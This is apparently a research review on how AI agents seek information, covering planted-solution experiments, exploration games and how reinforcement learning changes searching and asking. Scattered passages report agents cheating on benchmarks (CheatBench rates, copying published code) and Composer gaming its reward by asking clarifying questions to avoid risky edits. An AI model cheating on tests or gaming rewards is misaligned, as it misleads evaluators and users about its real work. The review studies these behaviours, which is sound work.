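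However, a high multiplier doesn't prove that a model weighs the value of each experiment against the time it takes. The models had to get the highest score they could within 40 hours, and they gained nothing by leaving hours unused. The time limit applied to the chip and didn't include the models' own reasoning. A model can also save hours by knowing more about machine learning and starting with a better idea. *TasteVal* shows that the best agents choose productive experiments, but not whether they would turn down an experiment that took more time than it was worth.

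The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts with the best runs first measured how much scores varied by chance, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Several models in the simulated protein laboratory had the opposite fault and used most of their measurements for repeats.

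The problems also had unusually clear feedback. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of them, the multiplier for Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four problems are too few to rule out chance, and the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage because the experts could see the scores while they worked.

### How people buy information

Non-experts can also misjudge what information is worth. Coffman, Kostyshak and Saygin (2025), in *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions*, ran a simulated hiring experiment with 3,200 online participants. Each participant judged whether each of five candidates had scored in the top half on a mathematics and science test, knowing what share of the candidate's group had done so. Half the participants could buy up to five signals about each candidate for 5 cents each, and the other half had to look at all five. Each signal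 was right 75% of the time. A correct judgment paid $7 and a wrong one paid 50 cents.

For a candidate from a group in which 60% had done well, the first signal raises the chance of a correct judgment from 60% to 75%. With $6.50 at stake, that increase is worth about 98 cents, almost twenty times the signal's price. A buyer who calculated correctly would always have bought at least three signals. The participants bought a median of two, and in about a quarter of cases they bought none.

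Participants who could choose how many signals to buy misjudged 25% of candidates, compared with 16% for those who had to see every signal. Perfect use of all five signals would have left an error rate of about 10%, so people also made less of the signals than they could have. In about half of the cases where participants stopped buying, another signal was worth more than 50 cents by their own stated estimate of the candidate.

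People in the hiring experiment knew the odds and the prices, which was enough for Qwen3-8B to play the box game almost perfectly, but they still bought too little information. The two tasks are too different to compare directly, however, and the stakes in the hiring experiment were low. Only one participant in ten received a bonus, based on one of the five candidates, so the first signal was effectively worth about 2 cents. The effective price fell in the same proportion, but the effort of thinking about another signal stayed the same. Coffman and colleagues gave people a small filler task for each signal they skipped, so that skipping wouldn't save time, but they acknowledge that they can't measure the mental effort.

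People don't always buy too little information. *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice* (2026) notes that the experimental evidence is mixed, and that people sometimes buy too much when information is expensive. Someone who buys too few signals at 5 cents and too many at a high price responds too little to the price, much as Qwen3-8B did when deciding whether to search.

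## Do agents investigate what their task does not require?

So far, agents have mostly been looking for things their tasks required. But an agent may also come across something useful that it wasn't looking for, or be free to decide what to learn about. These situations can better show whether agents have an interest in information that goes beyond their instructions.

### A solution in plain sight

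In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions to agents' tasks where the agents could come across them. Their April 2026 experiments cover three benchmarks: Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software) and AppWorld (managing things like email and calendars through simulated apps). In the first two, the solution was in a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, it was available through an extra command whose documentation stated that it "returns the complete solution to this task".

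The researchers counted a solution as seen if it appeared in the output of any command the agent ran. They counted it as used if the agent then referred to it in a command, even just to open the file. Each cell in the table gives the share of runs in which the agent saw the solution, followed by the share in which the agent used it.

| Model | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
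| gpt-oss-120b | 81% / 37% | 98% / 17% | 97.54% / 0.53% |
| GLM-4.7 | 79% / 50% | 53% / 6% | 100% / 0.3% |
| Command A Reasoning, trained on terminal tasks | 80% / 50% | 94% / 15% | 91% / 6% |

Agents often saw the AppWorld command because their instructions required them to open the help page that listed it, but they almost never tried it.

Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents lack "environmental curiosity", which they define as the capability to recognize and investigate unexpected but relevant observations. This differs from seeking information for its own sake. Opening the file took one command and could have finished the task, so even an agent pursuing only the task had good reason to open it. Judged by net value, ignoring the file is under-exploration.

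The agents were also inconsistent. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in only 37% of individual runs, but over ten attempts at each task it did so at least once on 82.5% of tasks. On AppWorld, it used the solution at least once in ten attempts on only 5% of tasks.

### What makes agents look

gpt-oss-120b used the solution more often on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench when it reasoned more. From low to high reasoning effort, use rose from 11% to 37% of runs on Terminal-Bench and from 0.8% to 17.4% on SWE-Bench, but stayed near zero on AppWorld. Part of the increase on Terminal-Bench came from seeing the solution more often, but the model also used a larger share of the solutions it saw, up from 18% to 46%.

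An extra tool had the opposite effect. When Engländer and colleagues gave agents on SWE-Bench a dedicated file editor as well as the command line, the agents used the solution less in all four combinations of model and harness. They say that removing the editor roughly doubled use, which is true of two of the four combinations. In the other two, use was about 1.1 and 1.5 times as high without the editor.

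The editor also made the agents better at the task. In one harness, gpt-oss-120b solved 12.0% of the tasks without the editor and 48.6% with it, even though the solution was available both times. An agent that can probably do the repair unaided has less to gain from an unfamiliar file, so some of the drop in use may be reasonable. The paper claims that the set-ups that make agents most curious also produce the best results on the ordinary benchmarks. This holds for the prompts the researchers tried but not for the editor.

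With a basic prompt, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 23% of Terminal-Bench runs. Telling it to explore its environment first raised this to 29%, and telling it to investigate every file it discovered raised it to 37%. The researchers used the last prompt for their main Terminal-Bench results, so the agents that ignored the solution file had been explicitly told to examine every file. That is a serious failure to follow instructions, but it isn't a good measure of what agents investigate on their own initiative.

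### Did the agents think it would be cheating?

An agent might also leave a planted answer alone because using it looks like cheating. People who evaluate AI systems see it as cheating too. The US standards agency NIST uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a test with information it wasn't meant to have. The prompts in the planted-solution experiments told agents to complete the task "all by yourself" without asking the user for help, and warned them that they would be graded.

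Engländer and colleagues tested whether the agents suspected a trap. They had GLM-4.7 read what each agent wrote in the three turns after it saw a solution it never used. GLM-4.7 found no case in which an agent suspected a trap, and found that agents stated a preference for their own approach in only 0.2% to 4.9% of cases.

The judge had no category for agents that thought using the solution would be cheating. It could have put such cases under "prefers own approach", or with those where the agent mentioned the solution but did nothing about it. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b mentioned the solution without acting on it in 45% of cases and never mentioned it in another 50%. It never mentioned the solution in 78% of cases on AppWorld and 97% on SWE-Bench. Not mentioning the solution suggests inattention more than concern about cheating, although a model's written reasoning may leave out things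 that affected its choice.

Renaming the file provides better evidence. When the researchers put the Terminal-Bench solution in a file called README.md, gpt-oss-120b opened it in 37.5% of runs, almost exactly as often as it had used solution.sh. Fear of cheating can't explain why agents ignored the README, because opening one is normal and an agent can't know the file contains the answer before opening it.

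Use of the solution also rose, from 37% to 53%, when the researchers interrupted gpt-oss-120b as it first saw the solution and asked whether anything it had observed might be relevant. This reminder drew attention to the file without giving permission to use it. Telling the agent to run the solution raised use to 95%, but that instruction both drew attention to the file and gave permission, so the result can't separate their effects.

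The paper's results therefore favor inattention as the explanation on Terminal-Bench, but they can't rule out scruples on AppWorld, where the gap is largest. The documentation for AppWorld described exactly what the command would do, and the researchers didn't try a neutral description. They could separate the explanations by telling agents that they may use anything they find, without mentioning a solution, or by planting something helpful but clearly legitimate, such as a worked example of a similar task.

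The distinction matters more for newer models, which differ greatly in their willingness to cheat. *CheatBench* (September 2026) reported overall cheating rates of 77.9% for Grok 4.7 and 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. In the experiments in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 episodes, and in 238 of them they told the user about a test that contradicted the specification. If either of these models left a planted solution alone, honesty would be a likely reason.

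Other recent agents readily use what they find. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.8 was supposed to write a new feature for a library website, but found the published code and copied it. *SEAR* (2026) reports robotics experiments in which agents based on an Opus model read files describing the simulated scene in 1,533 of 1,743 runs on one benchmark. Nobody had asked them to read these files, but doing so was allowed and it helped. The neglect that Engländer and colleagues found in the spring may not be typical of the strongest agents now.

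### Training on a narrow set of tasks

Engländer and colleagues also tested whether training affects how often agents use what they find. They trained versions of Cohere's Command A Reasoning on gpt-oss-120b's shortest successful run for each task. One version learned from AppWorld tasks and another from a wider variety of terminal tasks. The table shows how each did on AppWorld.

| Trained on | Solved, one attempt | Solved, ten attempts | Used the solution, one attempt | Used the solution, ten attempts |
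|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld tasks | 44% | about 66% | 3.7% | 26.9% |
| Varied terminal tasks | 35% | 69% | 6.3% | 41.5% |

The narrowly trained version was better at solving tasks on the first attempt, but it gained less from further attempts and used the solution less often. Engländer and colleagues conclude that narrow training reduces environmental curiosity and makes agents try a smaller range of approaches.

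The other benchmarks don't clearly support this. On SWE-Bench, the version trained on software repairs used the solution more often than the one trained on terminal tasks (21% compared with 15%). On Terminal-Bench, the version trained on AppWorld used the solution less often, but only because it saw the solution less often, and both versions used about 63% of the solutions they saw. The researchers don't report how often the model used solutions before this training, so the comparisons can't show that training lowered the rate.

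Keeping only the shortest successful runs may itself have had an effect, because it removes runs in which the agent looked around before acting. The researchers tried three ways of training agents to notice the unexpected, including one in which files disappeared and came back during a run. None of them made agents use the solution more.

### Looking when they shouldn't

Agents can also look at things they would do better to avoid. Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, built a world in which an agent can read records and then travel back in time once to change events. Anything the agent has read stays true, so reading the wrong record can prevent it from changing the fact it needs to change.

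DeepSeek Flash rarely read the harmful record, but Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-4o mini read it in a quarter to three quarters of episodes. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna played optimally when reading was harmless. Adding a one-sentence reminder to the rule prevented a third to a half of their mistakes, and repeating it on every record prevented most of them. They could evidently work out what a record would do, but often read it without checking. This looks more like a habit of reading whatever is available than a judgment about what is worth knowing.

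### Making discoveries in Little Alchemy 2

Some games leave the player to decide what to look for. In Little Alchemy 2, players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine them in pairs to create new elements. Water and fire make steam, for example. The game has 720 elements, and only about 1.3% of the 259,560 possible pairs produce anything.

*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) tested four models from 2024 on this game and compared their play with records from 29,493 human players.

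| Player | Elements found within 500 turns |
|---|---|
| o1 | 177 |
| People | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |

The comparison favors the models, because each played 500 turns while people played about 159 on average. These numbers therefore make GPT-4o and the Llama models look considerably better at exploring than they were, and make o1's lead over people look larger than it was. o1 may also have remembered some of the game's recipes, which players have published online.

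Pan and colleagues examined two reasons for choosing an element. One is uncertainty, meaning that the player hasn't used the element much:

$$U_e = \sqrt{\frac{\log T}{t_e + 1}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of turns so far and $t_e$ is the number of times the player has chosen element $e$. After 100 turns, an element the player has never chosen scores 2.15, and one chosen nine times scores 0.68.

The other reason is empowerment, which is how many further discoveries an element is likely to open up. "Human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one, so a player who wants to discover a lot should try to make a human first. The empowerment of combining $A$ and $B$ is

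$$E(A,B) = P(\text{success}) \sum_i P(\text{result is } i)\,E(i)$$

where $E(i)$ is the empowerment of element $i$.

People chose which elements to combine using both uncertainty, which requires only a count of past choices, and empowerment, which requires some idea of what an element might be good for. GPT-4o and the Llama models relied mainly on uncertainty and gave almost no weight to empowerment, while o1 gave empowerment more weight than people did. Making the models' choices more random led them to try more new pairs, but most of those pairs produced nothing.

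Pan and colleagues also looked inside Llama 3.1 70B for signals that tracked uncertainty, empowerment, and the model's choice. The signals for uncertainty and choice were strongest in the first two layers, while the one for empowerment was strongest at layer 72. They suggest that the model chooses before it has worked out what an element could lead to. The evidence is only suggestive because it is largely correlational. When they disabled the uncertainty signal, most of the model's moves became invalid, so they couldn't test its role properly. In the NeurIPS version, they add that a DeepSeek reasoning model repeatedly reviewed past attempts before choosing, which is consistent with the idea that more thinking helps.

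The players chose which discoveries to pursue, but they were instructed to discover new elements, so none of this shows whether a model wants to discover things.

### Choosing what to learn

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) left the goal more open. In their game, a player can brew any of six potions, each with a hidden recipe of two or four ingredients in a fixed order. After a short practice, on each of 144 turns, the player picks a potion, tries a recipe and finds out whether it worked. A surprise test at the end checks how many recipes the player knows.

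The 175 human participants didn't know there would be a test and earned nothing extra for learning recipes. Five models, most of them from 2025, each played a text version 50 times. In the table, variety is the entropy of the player's choices, which is 0 for a player who always picks the same potion and 1.79 for one who picks all six equally often.

| Player | Successful turns | Correct in the test | Repeated the last potion | Variety |
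|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% | 1.41 |

People typically learned recipes one at a time, then practiced them in rotation. Many tested the possible ingredient orders systematically. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B usually found one recipe that worked and brewed that potion for the rest of the game. Sonnet 4.5 kept choosing the first potion on the list, even though its attempts usually failed. Centaur, a model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments, moved between potions but learned little.

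Molinaro and colleagues compare GPT-5's pattern to "reward hacking", which is exploiting a loophole in how a task is scored. That seems harsh, because the instructions didn't tell the model to learn all the recipes. They described a game in which "you create potions", and making the same potion repeatedly is one way to play it. GPT-5 may have repeated itself because it was succeeding, but that doesn't explain why Sonnet 4.5 did.

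Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to learning for its own sake. It learned nearly every recipe, although nothing required it to, and succeeded on fewer turns than GPT-5, which succeeded more often by repeating itself. But Gemini may have taken the list of six potions as things it had to make. One game can't show whether, in other settings, it would give up successes to learn.

GPT-5 played with minimal reasoning. When the researchers prompted it to think step by step, its test score rose to 32%, but it repeated its last potion even more often. The newer GPT-5.4 played the human version of the game in a web browser, with medium reasoning. It repeated its last potion 84% of the time and got 18% of the test right. A little more reasoning evidently doesn't lead a model to try to learn the other recipes.

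### Which facts seem worth pursuing

De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, asked what kinds of information a model prefers when there is no decision for the information to improve. Interviewers face this problem because many different answers may be interesting. In October 2026, the researchers had 11 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, judge whether an argument was worth pursuing for a given topic. They scored each argument by the probability the model gave to "yes".

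The models often disagreed, with most correlations between pairs of models falling between 0.2 and 0.6. These differences strongly affected how many topics the models covered in simulated interviews of 100 steps. At each step, a model could ask about any of seven views, four of them usually on the current topic. Qwen2.5-14B covered an average of 45 topics, while Phi-4-mini stayed on topics longer and covered 23. An interviewer that chose at random would have covered 33.

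An agent that cares about learning should lose interest in a fact once it knows it. These models generally didn't, unless they were prompted to treat repeated information as less valuable. With that instruction, Qwen2.5-14B's average score for facts very similar to ones already confirmed fell from 0.82 to 0.26 when it could see the earlier answers. With a neutral prompt, the score fell only from 0.90 to 0.89. Some of the smaller models didn't discount repeated facts even with the instruction.

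These are quick judgments by fairly small models, with nothing at stake. Still, they make it hard to claim that these models have a general preference for knowledge, because a model with that preference would have no use for information it already had.

Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Question Curious?*, sorted the questions that assistants asked in four public collections of chats. They counted a question as curiosity-oriented if it looked for an explanation, an assumption or an alternative, such as "What else might explain this?", but not if it asked which format to use or whether to continue. Curiosity-oriented questions made up 17% to 28% of all questions in the October 2026 results. However, the chats mostly involve older models, and in one collection people wrote the assistant's replies.

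Users tended to give longer and more exploratory replies to curiosity-oriented questions. In a separate study, 50 participants usually preferred a direct answer, but more often picked the curiosity-oriented question as the response that would keep them thinking about the topic.

Borah and colleagues describe this as observable behavior, not an inner state. Many of the questions are also meant to make the user think, so they are weak evidence that the model itself is looking for information. A model that asks "What assumptions are you making?" may already know the answer, as a teacher might.

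### Sampling or investigating?

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues argue in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) that current language-model agents don't explore curiously. They start from the fact that a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, normally stay fixed while it is in use. An agent can try many ideas by sampling different outputs, and its observations change the text it responds to, but not the model.

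They contrast two agents investigating a new material. One generates a variety of hypotheses and tests them in no particular order. The other keeps several competing hypotheses, predicts what each experiment would show if each of them were true, and runs the experiment that best tells them apart. In their view, only the second agent is curious. More generally, a curious agent has to meet these conditions:

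1. It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. Its predictions improve during the task because of what it observes.
3. It chooses actions because it expects them to improve its predictions.
4. It keeps the improvement after the observations have left its context window, the text that the model can take in at once.
5. It decides for itself what to investigate.

The first four are enough for curiosity about a subject that someone else has chosen. The fifth applies only to open-ended curiosity.

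The third condition refers to improvement because of a well-known failure in earlier research. An agent rewarded for surprise can get stuck watching random noise on a television, since the noise is always surprising. Rewarding the agent for getting better at prediction avoids this, because its predictions of the noise can't improve.

Amayuelas and colleagues consider the objection that models do learn within the context window. As an agent gathers observations, its predictions about the environment can become more accurate even though its weights stay the same. They accept that this may meet the first two conditions, but argue that it fails the third because the agent still chooses its actions to complete the task, and the fourth because the improvement is lost once the text that produced it is gone.

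Mathematical results give some support for caution about the third condition. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) proves that the prediction errors of a model that learns in context can't, in general, provide an unbiased reward for learning when actions can change the environment. They can in a narrower class of problems, such as choosing which experiment to run on a system that stays the same. These results concern how to train a curious agent, so they don't settle whether an existing agent chooses actions in this way.

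The fourth condition may be easier to meet than the argument implies, because it applies to the whole agent, not only the model. An agent that writes down what it has learned can read its notes after the original observations are gone. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra seems to have met the first two conditions with its prediction-checking program, and its notes may meet the fourth. It is not known whether GPT-6 Astra chose any of its actions to improve its predictions.

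Amayuelas and colleagues cite the planted-solution experiments as evidence that agents don't improve their predictions by observing, but those experiments measured whether agents used a file, not whether their predictions improved. Elsewhere, Amayuelas and colleagues write more cautiously that curiosity "has not been demonstrated" when the relevant computation may be hidden inside a model. This is easier to defend than the claim that agents aren't curious.

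They also propose tests that don't require looking inside the model. One test for the third condition is to offer the agent actions about equally useful for the task and see whether it prefers the more informative one, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did when it took an unseen path over an equally long familiar one. The preference should also disappear when researchers remove whatever rewards the agent for learning, which is hard to do without knowing where in the model it is.

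This test requires equal usefulness because an agent that calculates the value of information will also choose informative experiments, keep its conclusions and improve its predictions, just to do its task better. It could therefore meet the first four conditions on many tasks without any interest in knowledge for its own sake.

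## How does training change how much agents search and ask?

Developers can change how much an agent searches, asks and looks around by changing what its training rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the behavior in its higher-scoring attempts more likely. This can increase or decrease information-seeking even when the reward depends only on the final answer.

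Many recent studies use a method called GRPO, in which a model makes several attempts at the same task and training compares them. If attempt $i$ earns a reward of $R_i$, its score is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover all the attempts at that task. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

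Suppose a model makes four attempts at a question and earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Both attempts that search are right, but only one of the two that don't search is. The three right answers score 0.58 each and the wrong one scores −1.73, so training favors searching. If all four attempts are right, they all score zero, and training does nothing to discourage an unneeded search.

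### Search as the default

*SAAS*, from May 2026, tracks how an agent's searching changes during training. When the reward covered only the final answer, the agent was searching in almost every attempt by step 50. The share of searches made after the agent already had enough evidence kept rising and eventually approached 50%.

A fixed penalty for searching, the obvious remedy, lowered accuracy compared with no penalty, and training collapsed at around step 250 as the model gave up searches it needed. One possible reason is that when every attempt at a hard question fails, the attempts that searched least get the best scores. The need for search also changes during training, as the share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

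The remedy in *SAAS* therefore keeps checking what the model knows. The model makes eight attempts at each question, four of them without the search tool, and the results determine the penalty:

- If at least two of the four attempts without the tool succeed, every search costs 0.05.
- If none of them succeeds but an attempt with the tool does, only extra searches cost 0.05. Extra searches are those beyond the fewest that any correct attempt used.
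- Otherwise, searching is free.

Only correct answers incur the penalty, and it begins only after the model has stopped improving with the answer-only reward.

GRPO magnifies even a small penalty, such as 0.05 per search. Suppose all four attempts with the tool are right and use 0, 1, 1 and 2 searches. Their rewards are 1, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.90, which give scores of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. A penalty ten times as large would give the same scores.

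The table shows averages over seven sets of questions.

| Model | Reward | Correct | Searches per question | Searched when it could answer unaided | Redundant searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Answer only | 46.5% | 2.26 | 100% | 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | With penalty | 45.8% | 1.13 | 60.6% | 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Answer only | 50.2% | 2.94 | 100% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | With penalty | 48.7% | 0.97 | 45.9% | 6.3% |
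| Qwen3-4B | Answer only | 53.6% | 2.21 | 100% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | With penalty | 52.8% | 1.25 | 47.5% | 6.1% |

The penalty cut searches by 43% to 67%. Accuracy fell only slightly on average, but by as much as 4.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several pages. For that model, the overall trade is worthwhile only if avoiding a search is worth more than about 0.8% of the value of a right answer. The redundancy rates for the answer-only models are far below the 50% seen during training, so 50% shouldn't be taken as typical of finished agents.

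### The same reward can end searching

Rewarding agents only for correct answers doesn't always make them search more. In *MultiAgent-OPD*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a team of agents that all ran on one copy of Qwen3-4B. A leader divided up each question, searchers looked for evidence and wrote reports, and an answerer gave the final answer. In one version, the searchers' reward depended only on whether the team's answer was right.

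After training, this team made no searches in 20,000 test runs, although its searchers still wrote reports in almost every run. It answered 17.8% of questions correctly, compared with 28.6% for the untrained team. Searching disappeared even though the leader earned a small bonus for search activity.

The result probably differs from that of *SAAS* because the reward reflects the value of a search less clearly in a team. A single agent that finds the right page can use it immediately, but a searcher in the team may find the right page and get no reward because the leader ignores its report. When Sun and colleagues instead trained the searchers to imitate a model that had already learned to search well, the team made 5.4 searches per question and answered 38.7% of questions correctly.

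The way answers are graded during training can affect how often agents finish within their budget. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares agents rewarded only for an exact match with agents that earned partial credit and a reward for correct formatting. Neither group was rewarded for searching itself, but the exact-match agents used up their budget without finishing in 22.0% of runs, compared with 4.6% for the others.

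Developers can also reward searching directly. *LexiHorizon* (2026) describes a bonus that grows with the number of tool calls, up to 30. The agent gets the bonus only if its answer earns some credit, so aimless searching alone isn't rewarded.

### Training that narrows exploration

*Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, May 2026) studied agents that have to look around simulated places instead of searching documents. It reported results from three text environments, which involve household chores, science experiments and crafting.

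They measured how much of its surroundings an agent discovered when it had no task:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{checkpoints discovered}}{\text{all checkpoints}}$$

A checkpoint is a place, an object or something the agent can do, such as opening a drawer. The researchers extracted the checkpoints from the software that runs each environment, so no model had to judge what counted as a discovery. Each agent had up to 100 actions and could stop at any time.

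| Model | Average coverage | After training on tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | 18.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | not trained further |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | not trained further |

Training on tasks made both small models explore less. In the science environment, Qwen2.5-7B stopped after an average of 7 actions, down from 63. In one bedroom, a task-trained model looked at the initial description and immediately declared itself done.

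The prompt included instructions to be curious and understand the environment fully, so the test doesn't show what agents choose to do on their own. Part of the drop in coverage may therefore come from a weaker ability to follow an unfamiliar instruction.

Ye and colleagues then trained models on both kinds of attempt, with five task attempts for every exploration attempt. They rewarded task attempts for success and gave each exploration attempt a reward equal to its coverage. The next table shows average task success when agents started immediately and when they could explore first.

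| Model | Training | Started immediately | Explored first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Tasks only | 68.4% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Tasks and exploration | 70.9% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | Tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Tasks and exploration | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Exploration training helped even when the agents had no time to explore beforehand. Among failed runs, the share of actions that repeated earlier ones fell from 63.4% to 24.9%, and the rate of information-seeking rose from 1.0% to 7.5%. The agents also recovered from some errors, which the task-trained model never did in these runs.

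The balance between the exploration and task rewards mattered. On household tasks, Qwen3-4B succeeded 49.7% of the time when trained on exploration alone, 84.6% when trained on tasks alone, and 90.5% when trained on the five-to-one mixture. However, the researchers didn't penalize agents for the actions they used to explore first. Exploring first added 2.3 points for Qwen3-4B, which might not justify the extra actions if each one carried a penalty.

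*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) describes similar loops in trained agents and proposes a penalty for actions that reveal nothing new. The penalty targets repetition without rewarding the agent for finding every object in the house.

### Why one agent searches more and the other explores less

The two studies gave agents different ways to get information, which may explain why rewarding only success increased searching in *SAAS* but reduced exploration in *Look Before You Leap*. A search in *SAAS* takes one familiar action, carries no penalty and often returns the fact needed to answer the question. An agent that always searches will do well, so training makes searching a habit.

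In a simulated house, looking around takes many actions, and most of what the agent finds is irrelevant to its current task. The agent gets no reward for learning that a drawer contains a pencil when the task is to cool a mug. It can often succeed by repeating a routine that worked on similar tasks, so training strengthens the routine.

Both agents repeat what worked in training. The search agent sends another query when it already has the answer, and the household agent repeats an action that has just failed. The household agent does this when its surroundings change. Ye and colleagues moved objects, added distracting ones, and changed what had to be done before an object could be used. The task-trained model's performance fell substantially, while the performance of the model trained to explore fell much less, especially when it could look around first.

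### Rewarding useful questions

Training an agent to ask a person is harder because the agent has to learn both when to ask and what to ask. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, September 2026) introduces CIGAsk, a method that rewards these two skills separately. The main test uses questions about financial tables, such as a request for an amount that the table lists for both 2018 and 2019.

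The reward for when to ask depends on whether the dataset labels the question as ambiguous:

| | Agent asks | Agent doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear question | −0.3 | 0 |

The reward for how to ask depends on how much the user's reply helps. A separate copy of the model, which doesn't change during training, estimates the probability of the correct answer $y^*$ with and without the reply:

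$$\text{gain} = \log P(y^* \mid \text{with reply}) - \log P(y^* \mid \text{without reply})$$

The agent receives a reward of 0.3 times this gain, within fixed limits. If a reply raises the probability from 10% to 40%, the gain is about 1.39 and the reward is about 0.42. Asking "Which period are you asking about?" can earn this reward, while a vague request for more context usually can't.

Li and colleagues removed each reward in turn from the training of Qwen2.5-7B. In the table, answer quality is the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one.

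| Rewards besides answer quality | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| When and how | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |
| When only | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| How only | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Neither | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |

Before reinforcement learning, the model never asked questions. Most of the later increase in asking came from the reward for when to ask, and the reward for how to ask made the questions more useful.

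The agent still makes many unnecessary requests for clarification. About 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous. If the test has the same proportion, roughly 60% of the agent's requests concern clear questions. The rewards partly explain this. If only the reward for when to ask counted, asking would have the higher expected reward whenever the chance of ambiguity was above one third. The reward for a helpful reply lowers that threshold.

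The starting model matters too. With the same rewards, Gemma-2-9B asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous questions but only 3.1% of clear ones. These results come from one training run per condition and a simulated user, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

### Ranking what is missing

CIGAsk relies on labels that mark which questions are ambiguous. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (April 2026) instead estimated which missing facts most hurt an agent's performance on software repairs. They removed different kinds of information from descriptions of software problems. Across 700 incomplete descriptions, the agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%.

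The researchers used Shapley values, which credit each kind of information with its average effect on predicted success across different combinations of the other kinds. They converted these values into weights and used them to reward questions. Their 8-billion-parameter model, CLARITI, only asks questions, and a separate agent repairs the software.

| Information | Weight | Share of GPT-5's questions | Share of CLARITI's questions |
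|---|---|---|---|
| What error occurs | 0.340 | 10.2% | 26.4% |
| How to implement the fix | 0.184 | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| Software version and settings | 0.163 | 19.5% | 16.1% |
| How to reproduce the problem | 0.143 | 30.2% | 19.6% |
| What should happen instead | 0.105 | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| Outside references | 0.065 | 2.2% | 5.5% |

The ranking is tentative because the confidence intervals overlap. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also argue that the information people omit most often isn't the most useful, but the figures in their text and table conflict. In the text, expected behavior is most often missing, from 65% of incomplete reports, and error information is missing from 33%. The table reverses the two figures, which would make error information both the most useful and the most often missing.

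The other three parts of CLARITI's reward favor questions that the description doesn't already answer, that aren't generic, and that the user could plausibly answer. On 250 repairs, the agent solved 22.4% without any questions, 35.6% with GPT-5's questions and 36.8% with CLARITI's. CLARITI's lead over GPT-5 amounts to only three repairs, but it asked 41% fewer questions (3.0 per task, compared with 5.1).

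Removing the weights from the reward lowered success to 32.0%. Removing the part about whether users could answer lowered it to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing, although the model still asked 2.5 questions per task. The model trained with the full reward could still improve, since the complete problem descriptions answered only about 37% of its questions.

### Questions that avoid a penalty

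Training can also increase asking by accident. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a case in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Composer, a coding model made by Cursor, learns from real users' reactions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a bad score by not editing. It began to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, and it made fewer and fewer edits until Cursor changed the reward.

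The reward would have encouraged Composer to ask these questions even if the answers were useless, though to a user it would have seemed more eager to understand the request. A rise in questions is therefore weak evidence that an agent is interested in the answers, unless we also know what asking allowed it to avoid.

Chance can also affect how much a trained agent asks. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) reports an experiment on ambiguous references in dialogue. In one training run, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 practice dialogues. By the end of training, it answered after one question in 84% of the dialogues that needed two or three. Models trained in other runs with the same method and reward didn't develop this habit.

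### How much of the behavior comes from training?

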